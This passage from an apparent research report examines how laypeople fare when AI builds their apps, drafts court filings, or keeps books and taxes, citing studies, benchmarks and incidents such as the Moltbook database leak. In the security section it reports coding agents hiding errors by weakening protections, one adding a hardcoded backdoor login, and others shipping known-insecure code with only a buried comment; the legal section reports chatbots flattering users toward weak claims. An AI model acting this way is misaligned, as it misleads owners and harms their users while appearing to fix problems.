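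When a customer called Anna logs in, the page requests her bookings and the database returns her two appointments. If the rules are missing, it still returns only those two, because the page requested nothing else. The owner could log in as Anna, then as Ben, then as herself, and see the right bookings every time. But a stranger can copy the key out of the page and send the same request without Anna's name in it. The database should return nothing, but if the rules are missing, it returns every customer's name, address and telephone number.

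The two versions of the site differ only in how they respond to a request that the site itself never sends. Someone who knows about row-level security can send that request in a minute.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had this fault. Its founder had announced that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers browsed the site like ordinary visitors in January 2026 and found the Supabase key within minutes. They then requested three rows from the table of agents and received the agents' names and access tokens, which work like passwords. The database should have returned an empty list or an error.

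The database held 1.5 million of these tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. The tokens belonged to agents owned by only about 17,000 people, so the number of people affected was far smaller than 1.5 million. Still, a stranger could have taken over any account, and Wiz showed that strangers could also rewrite other users' posts. The fault was easy enough to find that another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, discovered it independently. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that the company had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded applications.

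Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 on 31 January, and within an hour and a half the Moltbook team made its first repair, which closed three tables. A second repair closed several more, but Wiz then discovered that strangers could still alter posts. After the team fixed that, Wiz found further open tables, which the team closed at 01:00. A layperson therefore needs more help than a report of the defect, because an owner who could not tell that her site was open also cannot tell whether a repair has closed it.

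### The Red Access survey

Other applications leak data even when their code has no hidden fault. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), the Israeli security company Red Access found about 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. Some of these tools made new applications public unless the user changed a setting. Axios itself looked at several exposed applications, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and another with a British cabinet supplier's complete conversations with customers.

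Most websites are supposed to be public, so the 380,000 are not all leaks. Axios reports that about 5,000 contained sensitive company data. The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026) gives a lower count from the same investigation, in which roughly 5,000 looked corporate and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. These counts put the share with sensitive data between about 0.5% and 1.3%. The platforms disputed the findings. Replit's chief executive said that public applications are meant to be reachable, and Base44 and Lovable complained that Red Access had not given them the addresses they needed to investigate. Axios saw some leaks for itself, but the totals come only from Red Access.

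A layperson could catch this kind of exposure just by opening the address in a browser where she isn't logged in and seeing whether the customer list appears. But she would first have to know that the setting exists, or at least wonder who else can see the page.

### How often deployed applications are insecure

The study by Deng and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to find out how many applications have faults that take some skill to exploit, which incidents and surveys of open pages do not show. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for traces left by Lovable and by Anthropic's Claude Code, and discarded projects that were tiny, enormous or undocumented. From the rest, they kept those in which AI had made the first saved change and at least 90% of all changes and lines. Of the 8,695 web applications that remained, 984 were live on the internet, and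 the researchers drew 200 of these at random.

Two AI auditing systems, each using two sets of security instructions, examined every application. They produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates, which Deng and colleagues reduced to 2,125 candidate faults. Another agent checked whether an attacker could reach each one and ran harmless probes on the live sites, which left 1,287 faults. Two of the researchers then reviewed these independently and kept only those they both judged exploitable.

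That left 1,186 vulnerabilities, of which they rated 219 critical, 561 high, 295 medium and 111 low. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one. The most common type was broken access control, where the program fails to check whether a visitor is allowed to see or do something. It affected 64% of the applications. Two outside researchers audited 20 of the projects without seeing the results and found no vulnerabilities missing from the list.

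The human review makes the count fairly credible, but the 91% figure doesn't distinguish an application with one minor fault from one with an open database. All the programs had public code, which makes faults easier to find, and the rate may differ for private business software. The study also selected applications by how much of the code AI wrote, not by whether their owners could read it, so some of the 200 may belong to programmers who can.

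More than half of the faults (658) broke a security rule that the request had not mentioned, such as checking permissions on the server. Another 100 appeared when an agent removed a visible error by weakening a protection. In one case, an agent got around a login problem by adding a second way in, with a fixed username and password written into the code. An owner who reported the broken login and then saw it working would have good reason to think the problem was fixed.

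Deng and colleagues also tested what makes such faults less likely. For 70 of the faults, they reconstructed the project as it was just before the fault appeared and had agents redo the same job three times in each of eight set-ups.

| Set-up | Runs in which the fault came back |
|---|---|
| Short request in non-expert language | 25.7% |
| The same, asking for code that is ready for production | 11.0% |
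| The same, with a ready-made set of security instructions for the agent | 11.9% |
| The same, asking for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| The same, asking the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| The same, with a stronger model | 26.2% |
| The same, with a weaker model | 39.5% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

A layperson can add "ready for production" to a request as easily as anyone. Copying technical instructions she does not understand seems to be a bad idea, apparently because the agent follows them literally and uses less of its own judgment. In 90 of the 434 runs in which the fault came back, the agent acknowledged the risk but still delivered the insecure code. It often added a warning or a code comment instead of a fix, and a user who never opens the code will not see the comment.

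### Working code and secure code

Benchmarks can test whether software works separately from whether it is secure, a distinction its owner cannot make. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 programming tasks. They removed the code around each vulnerability, described what that code should do without mentioning security, and had six AI agents write the missing code. One set of hidden tests checked that the program worked, and another attacked it while it was running.

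Depending on the agent, 73.6% to 91.3% of the programs worked. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced a program that worked and withstood the attacks in 25.1% of tasks. For GPT-5.6-Sol, the published rates imply that about 72% of its working programs were vulnerable. An earlier benchmark, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), also found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of the working code.

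An agent's own testing can miss the same things as the owner's. In one task, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a feature for importing files, wrote 33 checks for it and fixed a problem with damaged archives. The feature passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because an attacker could upload a file that made the program create objects the attacker chose.

The benchmark measures how agents perform on tasks where a mistake is likely. Wu and colleagues built every task around a place where the original developers had left a security hole, and they favoured the harder cases. These percentages therefore do not mean that three quarters of AI-written software is insecure.

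Agents handled the computer's memory safely in 34% of the relevant tasks, but withheld information that should have stayed private in less than 1%. This is because careful programmers routinely write memory protections, while the right privacy protection depends on who is supposed to see what, which the request did not specify. Adding a sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6-Sol's combined score from 24.7% to 46.2% and helped two other models nearly as much, but it barely helped a fourth, and private information remained almost as exposed as before. Stating that only the owner and the customer may see a booking might work better, and the owner could write that without knowing any code.

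### Whether users notice the faults

The best-known experiment on AI help and code security predates agents that build whole applications. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, and 14 could not. Those with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often on four of the five tasks and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

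All the participants could program, since the researchers had screened out anyone who couldn't read a simple loop. They also wrote their solutions piece by piece and chose what to copy from the assistant. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about today's agents or about people who read no code. Its warning about confidence has held up best, though later surveys complicate that too.

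Fawzy and colleagues surveyed 162 vibe coders in three equal groups of non-developers, novices and professionals. The groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they agreed that AI-generated code looks correct but hides deeper problems, so non-developers seem to know about the danger in general. But they were more likely to give up on debugging because they could not understand the code, and they were the only group in which anyone reported never checking it before use. About 45% of professionals said they always check.

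People were describing their own habits, so their answers don't measure skill. When Fawzy and colleagues controlled for how much people used AI tools and how much they programmed without them, a person's group no longer predicted how often they checked. People who programmed more without AI checked more often. Practice, rather than job title, may explain how often people check, although a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether practice leads people to check more.

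Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, measured how well people could spot an AI's mistakes, though in data analysis rather than software. They showed ten marketing and sales professionals plain-language explanations of the AI's work, warned them that it often contained mistakes, and offered a bonus to the three who did best. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and half of the participants noticed. Everyone missed some serious flaws, including ones that required no technical knowledge to spot. When Virk and Liu listed the steps of the pricing task separately for a second group, eight of nine people caught the error.

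Neither study had programmers and non-programmers look for the same security faults, so the size of the gap between them is unknown. Virk and Liu's experiment does suggest that a clear explanation helps with mistakes that the explanation reveals. It would not reveal a missing database rule unless the agent had detected the problem and mentioned it.

### Human-written code and harmless tools

People write insecure software too. Perry and colleagues cite research that found vulnerabilities in 95% of Android applications because developers had misused cryptographic tools, which makes 91% look less remarkable. Deng and colleagues found broken access control in 64% of applications, compared with 3.74% in industry figures, but they warn against comparing the two directly because the methods and samples differ greatly. A fair test would have professionals and agents build the same applications and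 the same auditors examine both. Without such a test, the evidence supports the claim that vibe-coded applications are often insecure, but not that they are less secure than what a hired programmer would have delivered.

Some findings are more encouraging. SecurityWeek describes a study by Xint in which injection faults, where a program runs hostile input as a command, barely appeared. Deng and colleagues found them in 54% of their applications, so the rate evidently depends on which programs researchers examine and how. The security company Invicti generated more than 20,000 applications with various models, and its *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) reports that security had improved overall but several weaknesses remained very common.

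Platforms have also begun to look for faults themselves. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) describes a Lovable feature that uses language models to scan an application and can repair the faults it finds. Wiz recommends that tools switch on row-level security by default. The default is probably more valuable to a layperson than the scan, because it protects an owner who has never heard of the setting and would not think to run a scan.

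Many vibe-coded programs need little protection. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, 65% of non-developers used vibe coding for hobbies or creative projects and 28% for work. If someone makes a program that renames holiday photos on their own laptop, a security hole in it exposes nobody, and they can see whether the names are right. A hidden defect would do almost no harm, so it is sensible to accept the program without reading its code.

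A program's size is a poor guide to whether it is harmless. The 15 smallest applications that Deng and colleagues audited still had about two vulnerabilities each. The risk depends more on what data a program holds and who can reach it, and both can change after the program is finished. A list that an employee builds for their own use becomes riskier when the whole department starts adding customers' details to it. Even with a private tool, if the owner publishes code that contains a key to a paid service, strangers can use the key and run up charges.

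### Who bears the harm

A leak mostly harms an application's users rather than the person who built it. Red Access found one application that exposed summaries of conversations between doctors and patients at a hospital, and another that exposed conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children. A fault in Moltbook exposed private messages, some of which contained keys to users' accounts with OpenAI, an unrelated company.

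The users are less able to check the software than the owner. They see the same working page, but they usually do not know that an agent wrote it or that nobody read the code.

Deng and colleagues advise people to treat vibe-coded applications as prototypes and not to expose them casually to real users. This is stricter than necessary for a page showing a shop's opening hours and photographs, but it seems right for a site that stores customers' addresses until someone competent has tried to read those addresses without permission.

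## Court filings by people without lawyers

A person who sues without a lawyer and has an AI system draft the papers needs to know whether the draft is any good before she files it. The other side has every reason to look for faults in it, and a judge has to rule on them. Such faults therefore draw attention much sooner than an open database behind a working website, which can go months before anyone tries to read it. But the court's check comes after she has filed, and she can lose the case as a result.

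American courts call people who represent themselves pro se, or self-represented, litigants. Many of them ask a chatbot to write a document and then file it themselves. They delegate less than they would by having an agent run the whole case, but they still depend on work they cannot judge. Courts keep public records of the outcomes, which is rare for delegated work.

### From checking a citation to deciding whether to sue

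Suppose a warehouse worker loses her job a week after asking for time off for surgery. She thinks her employer fired her because of her illness, and she asks an AI system to draft a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. The system produces 14 pages that cite 20 court decisions.

She can most easily check whether those decisions exist. Looking up each one in a free online archive takes a few minutes and no legal training. A missing decision should worry her, but it may still be real, because free archives have gaps.

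It is harder to check whether a decision says what the complaint claims. A person without a lawyer can search the decision for an exact quotation, but she also has to tell whether the passage is the court's own ruling or its summary of an argument it rejected. She then has to find out whether a later court has overruled the decision, which lawyers use paid services to track.

Checking whether the claim is legally sound is harder still, because the claim can fail even if all 20 decisions are real and accurately quoted. In the United States, a worker who alleges disability discrimination generally has to file a complaint with a federal agency within 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, before she can sue. If she missed that deadline because she had never heard of it, like the shop owner with the card companies' rules, nothing in the 14 pages will look wrong to her.

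Whether she should sue at all depends on her chances, what a court would award, what the case would cost, how much sleep she would lose over it, and whether the employer would have settled. Experienced lawyers get such forecasts wrong, but she knows better than any lawyer what she wants from the case. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* mentions a suit against OpenAI in which an insurer alleges that the company's tool convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement.

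A draft can look much better without improving on these harder points. The Decoder reports the case of Donald Sauve, a 69-year-old from Minnesota who sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge after a divorce. A federal court dismissed his first, handwritten complaint within a month because it lacked jurisdiction, the power to hear the case. Three months later he filed a new complaint with the help of ChatGPT and Claude. It was neatly typed and came with 50 additional filings, including a "Case Law Synthesis" of supposedly helpful precedents. Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case again in a 14-page ruling.

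### Why invented citations get the attention

Court decisions invented by AI systems, usually called hallucinations, get most of the publicity because anyone can check whether a case exists. Judges and journalists then have a clear error to write about. A claim that fails because the plaintiff missed a deadline looks like any other lost case, and nobody records whether an AI system overlooked the deadline.

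The main source of figures is a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France. It lists court decisions dealing with material that AI made up, though he says it does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court. It held 2,334 cases from dozens of countries by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October. Self-represented people accounted for 885 of these (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%), with experts, judges, prosecutors and others making up most of the rest. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

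These figures can't be used to calculate an error rate for either group, because nobody knows how many filings used AI and contained no invented material, or how many contained invented material that nobody noticed. Judges may also be more likely to write about a lawyer's fake citation than a layperson's, or the reverse. Some entries record only a warning rather than a punishment.

The 587 entries involving lawyers all concern people trained to look up a case, and most of the self-represented litigants could have looked it up too. So the database mostly records people who could have checked and did not. Besides invented cases, Charlotin marks false quotations and misrepresented law. One self-represented litigant in Hawaii submitted two of each in 2024. But a filing that accurately cites real cases in support of a hopeless claim would not appear.

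Invented citations may be declining. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools. The counts for recent quarters may still rise as older decisions are found. If the fall is real, it is a large improvement, because the use of AI in court was growing over the same months. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

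Even if AI invented fewer citations, subtler errors would be just as hard to catch. In *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026), Stanford law professor Dan Ho told Focal News that he worries about AI that invents no cases but builds an argument nobody should rely on. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* describes a lawyer's proposed agreement between the parties that left out details required by the judge's procedures, even though the two sides had just discussed them. A search for fake cases would not have caught the omission. Rules have so far focused on errors that such a search can catch. For example, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new Florida rule under which filings must verify that the authorities they rely on "exist and are accurately cited".

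### How many people sue on their own, and how many use AI

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) uses records from more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, people represented themselves in about 11% of cases. The share was still 11.4% in fiscal 2023, but rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. There were 41,490 self-represented cases in 2025, compared with an earlier average of 23,210 a year. The number of cases with lawyers did not decline, so there is no sign that clients are leaving their lawyers in large numbers.

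Almost all of the increase came from people starting lawsuits. It was concentrated in types of case where many people already went without a lawyer, such as civil rights and employment discrimination, and was nearly absent from fields like patents. Shah and Levy suggest that much of the work in civil rights and discrimination cases is writing a well-organised account of what happened, which AI has made easy, while a patent suit needs expertise throughout.

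To look for AI-written text in the complaints themselves, they ran a sample of 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The sample includes lawyers' complaints, and the archive it came from holds too few from self-represented people, so the 18% is not an estimate of how many self-represented people use AI.

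State courts, which handle over 90% of American civil cases, may receive many more AI-drafted filings than federal courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study, published in November 2026, of complaints from four state courts. In Santa Clara County, California, the share of examined complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. Focal News reports that the share among self-represented people there rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, compared with about a third of complaints filed by lawyers. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026), the figure of over a third also covers San Francisco and excludes debt collection cases.

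The Stanford researchers also found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. The narrow vocabulary and stock phrases of legal writing make AI text harder to detect, and commercial detectors may never have been trained on it. The researchers therefore collected nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had identified fake citations, where somebody had almost certainly used AI. They then estimated how many new complaints resemble those filings more than they resemble complaints from before ChatGPT.

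This is a clever way around the lack of labelled examples, but the known cases come from people who got caught. The method may miss someone who carefully rewrites an AI draft in her own words, because the result probably resembles neither group's writing.

### How the cases end

On the whole, self-represented people are not doing worse in court than before, which suggests that AI has not mainly let in hopeless claims. Shah and Levy compared cases that ended within 180 days of filing.

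| How self-represented cases ended | Before AI | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| Parties settled | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

Dismissals and losses together fell from 79% to 76%, which is not a sign that quality collapsed. However, the table excludes cases that took longer than six months, which may well include many of the stronger ones.

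*The New Pro Se*, by Cohen-Sasson, makes a more direct comparison, between complaints that look AI-written and others from the same period. The first part covers 2.8 million federal filings and finds nearly the same increase in self-represented plaintiffs as Shah and Levy, from 11.33% to 16.94%. This only weakly confirms their finding, since both studies use the same court records. The second part examines the text of 12,842 complaints by self-represented people, in civil rights and in a mixed group of claims under other federal laws.

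AI prose tends to have sentences of more even length, use certain words unusually often, and repeat its vocabulary less. Cohen-Sasson ranked every complaint on each of these features and flagged those whose average rank was above the 75th percentile. Some earlier complaints were also flagged, so Cohen-Sasson counted only the increase in the flagged share after ChatGPT's release. Among complaints written without a court's printed form, that increase was 13.9 percentage points.

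The flagged complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 in the others. But judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases that had ended, compared with 53.6% of the rest, and more of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered. The warehouse worker, looking at two drafts, would probably have preferred the one with more citations. American federal courts, however, ask whether a complaint states facts that make the claim plausible, and citations don't make up for missing facts.

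The flagged complaints also had no better win rate, at 6.4% compared with 8.4% for the other group. This is very weak evidence, because only 47 of the flagged cases had ended in a clear judgment for one side. Three of those were wins, and a fourth would have raised the rate above 8.4%.

The two studies are consistent with each other. Flagged complaints made up about a sixth of the closed cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison. If they fail 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall failure rate rises by only a little over one point, which Shah and Levy could easily miss amid normal variation.

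### Why neither study shows what AI caused

People tend to conflate the claim that AI caused the additional lawsuits with the claim that it made people lose.

It is hard to tell whether ChatGPT caused the increase in lawsuits, mainly because everyone got access to it at the same time, leaving no group without it for comparison. Shah and Levy say they do not claim to have identified a causal effect, but their conclusion calls the increase "technology-driven". Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticizes them for this. It wrongly treats all 1,600 sampled complaints as the work of self-represented people, but it raises other explanations for the increase that the study did not rule out.

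The economy is one possible explanation for the rise in cases brought without a lawyer. Household debt grew after 2021, and people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. The response to Shah and Levy reads their data as showing that the self-represented share also rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, which would mean the share was less stable before the recent rise than it seemed. But people sued over a debt are defendants, and the number of cases with a self-represented defendant fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896. Hardship might still lead people to bring claims without a lawyer. If it were the main reason for the rise, we would expect more plaintiffs to ask the court to waive its filing fee, but Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented cases with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

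The response also points out that federal agencies cut back their enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025, which left people to sue for themselves. This could explain some of the jump that year, but not the earlier rise to 14.5% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024.

Its doubts about the detector seem to me the wrong way round.

Pangram produced just one false alarm on the 800 complaints from before 2023, which partly answers the response's objection that nobody had tested it on legal text. Missed AI text is the bigger risk. The response cites a study in which paraphrasing cut a detector's success rate from 70.3% to 4.6%, and the Stanford researchers found that existing detectors, including Pangram, either failed on court filings or needed extensive tuning. The 18% figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and the upward trend is more reliable than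 any single year's figure.

The claim that AI made people lose is weaker still, because litigants chose whether to use it. Someone whose case several lawyers have turned down has more reason to try a chatbot, and lawyers tend to turn down weak cases. Flagged complaints were also more likely than the others to come from people who had not appeared in the sample before (79.4% against 70.2%), and newcomers might do worse with any kind of help. Cohen-Sasson offers such selection as one explanation. Another is that AI improves a complaint's presentation but not its substance. A third is flattery, since chatbots tend to agree with their users and may persuade a person that a poor claim is a good one. The study cannot separate these explanations, so it cannot show whether chatbots harmed people by flattering them or whether the same people would have lost anyway or never sued.

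Timing may also account for part of the gap. The share of flagged complaints rose steadily from 2023 to 2025, so the flagged cases are newer on average. Many newer cases are still open, and those that have closed did so quickly, often through dismissal. The flagged group could therefore show more dismissals even if AI made no difference. The comparison also puts careful users in the wrong group, because someone who thoroughly reworked an AI draft would count as not having used AI.

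A randomized experiment could settle much of this by offering AI help to some would-be plaintiffs and comparing how the two groups fared, including the people in each who decided not to sue.

### Where AI seems to help

Some judges have seen filings improve. Vera Scanlon, chief magistrate judge in the Eastern District of New York, told a conference that her court had seen "better pleadings" from self-represented people and some better-informed replies to motions to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. She also recalled a brief that seemed to make a lot of sense until she found that it cited nonexistent cases. A clear document saves a judge from having to work out what the plaintiff is complaining about, even if the judge then has to look up every citation.

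Nan Zhong, a father who sued universities that had rejected his son, has used AI in place of a lawyer and has had some procedural successes. Many people who represent themselves fail on procedure, so his successes are evidence that AI can get a layperson through steps that used to require a lawyer. However, a procedural ruling usually doesn't settle whether the underlying claim has merit.

Outcome percentages stayed stable in self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, but the number of settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. Shah and Levy's records do not give the settlement amounts, and some of these plaintiffs might have settled without suing. Still, several hundred more plaintiffs now reach some agreement each quarter. Dismissals also rose, from about 1,200 a quarter to more than 2,500, but it would be odd to count the additional settlements as a failure for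 that reason.

Many of these litigants would otherwise have no legal help, so the fair comparison is between using AI and having no help. Ho told Focal News that AI could improve complaints by that standard, and access to justice is a serious reason for letting people use it. Sauve had already lost without AI before he used it and lost again.

### Can a layperson meet a duty to check?

When people file drafts without checking them, courts and opponents have to do the checking. In Shah and Levy's data, the average self-represented case had 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and the like) in its first 180 days by mid-2025, up from 16.9. This increase and the larger number of cases raised the total per court by 158%. Cases with lawyers also became 23% busier. Somebody had to read and catalogue each of Sauve's 50 additional filings, and Schiltz ordered the court to shred any further ones without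 notice.

Courts have begun to make litigants responsible for checking AI drafts. In September 2026 the UK's Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals in workplace disputes, ruled in a case involving a 132,000-word argument from ChatGPT that parties without a lawyer must check AI drafts too. Just reading that argument once would take almost nine hours at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute.

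A litigant without legal training can meet a duty to check that the cases she cites exist, and usually that quotations appear in them. Requiring this is reasonable, since it takes her minutes per case and saves the other side and the judge from doing it. She can only partly check whether a case supports her argument. She could not meet a duty to make sure the argument is legally sound, because she lacks the legal knowledge to do so, which is why she needed the draft. Courts do not demand that even of lawyers, who regularly lose arguments they believed in.

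A litigant's own impression of an AI draft is not much of a safeguard. In *Objection Overruled!* (2025), Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues ran three experiments with 288 laypeople in total. When participants did not know who had written a piece of legal advice, they were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. In a separate experiment, participants could tell the two apart more often than chance, so the texts did differ in ways that laypeople notice. The preference does not show that the model's advice was worse, but it suggests that a litigant who finds an AI draft convincing has learned little about whether it will convince a judge.

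A narrow duty could even mislead the warehouse worker. After spending an evening confirming that all 20 decisions exist, she may feel that she has checked her complaint and file it with more confidence, although she has missed the agency's deadline. A court that imposes the duty could reduce this risk by saying what the check does not cover.

She can control the length of her filing without any training. She could file only what she has read herself and can explain in her own words if the judge asks. That would not fix a bad claim, but it would rule out most arguments as long as 132,000 words, and having to explain the claim might show her where she does not understand it.

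Penalties give people a reason to do the checks they are able to do. Using Charlotin's database, Bloomberg Government counted at least 24 self-represented people whom United States courts had fined over their use of AI between mid-2023 and about March 2026. A litigant can avoid citing a case that does not exist, but fining her for failing to see that a real case did not apply would often punish her for not being a lawyer.

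## Bookkeeping, taxes and investments run by AI agents

Usually nobody checks a small firm's accounts for mistakes the way an opponent in a lawsuit checks the other side's papers, and the tax authority examines only a small share of returns, often long after filing. The totals have to agree with each other and with the bank, which catches some errors, but they can agree even when the entries behind them are wrong. Some financial actions also take effect immediately. Money sent to the wrong supplier may never be recovered, and anyone reversing an unwanted trade has to accept the new price.

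### An error that survives reconciliation

Suppose the shop owner has an agent keep her books. She pays $1,000 a month on a loan. Over the year, $2,400 of her payments is interest and $9,600 repays what she borrowed. The interest is an expense and reduces her taxable profit, but the repayment does not, because the loan never counted as income. The agent records all twelve payments to the lender as interest.

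Bookkeepers record every transaction twice, once in the account the money leaves and once in the account that shows where it went. The agent subtracts $12,000 from cash and adds $12,000 to interest, so the two sides match. It then reconciles the books by comparing the cash account with the bank statement. These also match to the cent, because $12,000 did leave the bank.

| | Correct books | Agent's books |
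|---|---|---|
| Sales | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Interest | $2,400 | $12,000 |
| Other costs | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Taxable profit | $37,600 | $28,000 |
| Tax, at an invented rate of 30% | $11,280 | $8,400 |

Her return understates her tax by $2,880, and all she notices is a low bill. Good tax software would not help, because it would correctly calculate the tax on an incorrect profit figure. The IRS, the American tax authority, normally has three years to demand the unpaid tax.

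She could catch this error without knowing any accounting, as long as she knew that the loan balance in the agent's books should match the one on the lender's statement. The books still show the whole loan outstanding, while the statement shows $9,600 less.

### Tests of agents on bookkeeping

In 2025 the research group Penrose had leading models close a year of a real software company's books, month by month, and compared the results with a human accountant's. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models finished the first month with balances typically within 1% of the accountant's. Their errors then compounded until balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. A client who checked the first month carefully and trusted the agent afterwards would have missed the larger errors.

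*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of nine newer models, with 160 month-end tasks at ten invented companies. Accounting experts wrote and solved the tasks and drew up about 14 grading criteria for each. The agent received a short request and had to find the evidence in the company's files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. One model got 21.5% of the tasks completely right at least once in eight attempts, but no model got more than 2.6% right all eight times, so one correct result is weak evidence that the next will be correct. The top score on the current leaderboard, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, is 71.5%, but it uses only 100 tasks, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Even the best models still complete few tasks fully on the first try.

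One published task resembles the loan example. A law firm had paid outside lawyers $23,500 for work on a client's case and recorded it as an expense instead of an advance on the client's behalf, which is an asset. Muse Spark 1.1 was explicitly asked to look for errors of this kind. It compared the firm's ledger of advances with its main accounts, found a balance of zero in both, and reported that they reconciled apart from $2,950 of mislabelled items. It treated the zero balance as evidence that nothing needed correcting, and never opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the cost.

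Misjudgements like this are typical of the best models. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 low-scoring attempts by the top three models. Faulty reasoning was the main problem in 59% to 79% of them, depending on the model, and misuse of the software was the main problem in none. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. A layperson reviewing that entry would see a tidy record with a supporting document.

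These failure rates are too high to use in the break-even rule for unchecked delegation when the task is ordinary bookkeeping, because the designers planted contradictions in the files and chose tasks on which three leading models had scored badly. Models did much better on routine entries in a software vendor's test described by ERP News, sorting transactions and writing journal entries with over 90% accuracy, though they did far worse on the month-end close. But in 2025 Public Accountant reported another vendor's finding that no general-purpose model classified more than 70% of real small-business transactions correctly. Even at 90% accuracy, a shop with 300 transactions a month would have 30 misclassified.

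### Tests on tax returns

In a 2026 survey reported by Quartz (2026), 46% of Americans said they trust AI for tax advice and 21% said they would use it to help do their taxes that year.

The year before, models were poor at this. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave them every fact needed for 51 fairly simple federal returns. The best model got 81% of the lines right but only 32% of the returns, because one mistake carries into the lines that depend on it. Some mistakes were tiny, as when one model used the percentage rates to calculate a tax of $2,789 but the official table gives $2,792. When errors of up to $5 a line were allowed, the best model got 52% of the returns right.

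*TaxLab*, from the Columbia University research group DAPLab, is a harder test, and newer models do much better on it. Its 55 returns cover 63 tax issues. The agent starts with some facts missing and has to notice the gaps and question a simulated taxpayer, who answers only what it asks. Claude Opus 5.5 got every checked field right in 64.0% of returns, the highest share of any model. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the correct final outcome most often, in 81.8%. Since at most 64.0% of Fable 5.1's returns were entirely right, at least 17.8% had the correct outcome but an error elsewhere. So even a taxpayer who knew the right final figure could not use it to confirm the rest of the return. An error elsewhere in the return may be harmless this year but cost money later if the wrong figure carries over into the next one.

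Business tax is even harder. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) consists of 193 research questions, mostly on corporate tax. The leading model scored 77.64% with partial credit but got only 49.22% of the questions fully right. The models that wrote the shortest answers got the fewest questions fully right, apparently because they left things out. On one published question, 11 of the 18 models missed the same essential point about New York's rules, so a user who asked a second model could easily have received an answer with the same omission.

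Omissions are especially hard for a layperson to notice. RealClearMarkets' *Why Taxpayers Shouldn't Rely Exclusively On AI* (2026) points out that if people do not realise they may qualify for a deduction, the model may never raise it. Delayed feedback may not reveal the omission either, because an auditor looking for unpaid tax has a reason to find the shop owner's loan error, but nobody has much reason to find a deduction she never claimed.

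### How laypeople respond to financial advice

Some financial choices have a right answer that anyone with a calculator can find. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, offered people two funds that tracked the same invented index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and fund B charged 6 units and 3%. Someone who invests 100 units at a time keeps 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 of them with A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 with B, and the market then multiplies both by the same amount. B is therefore better whatever the market does. (For people who invest 66 units or less, A is.)

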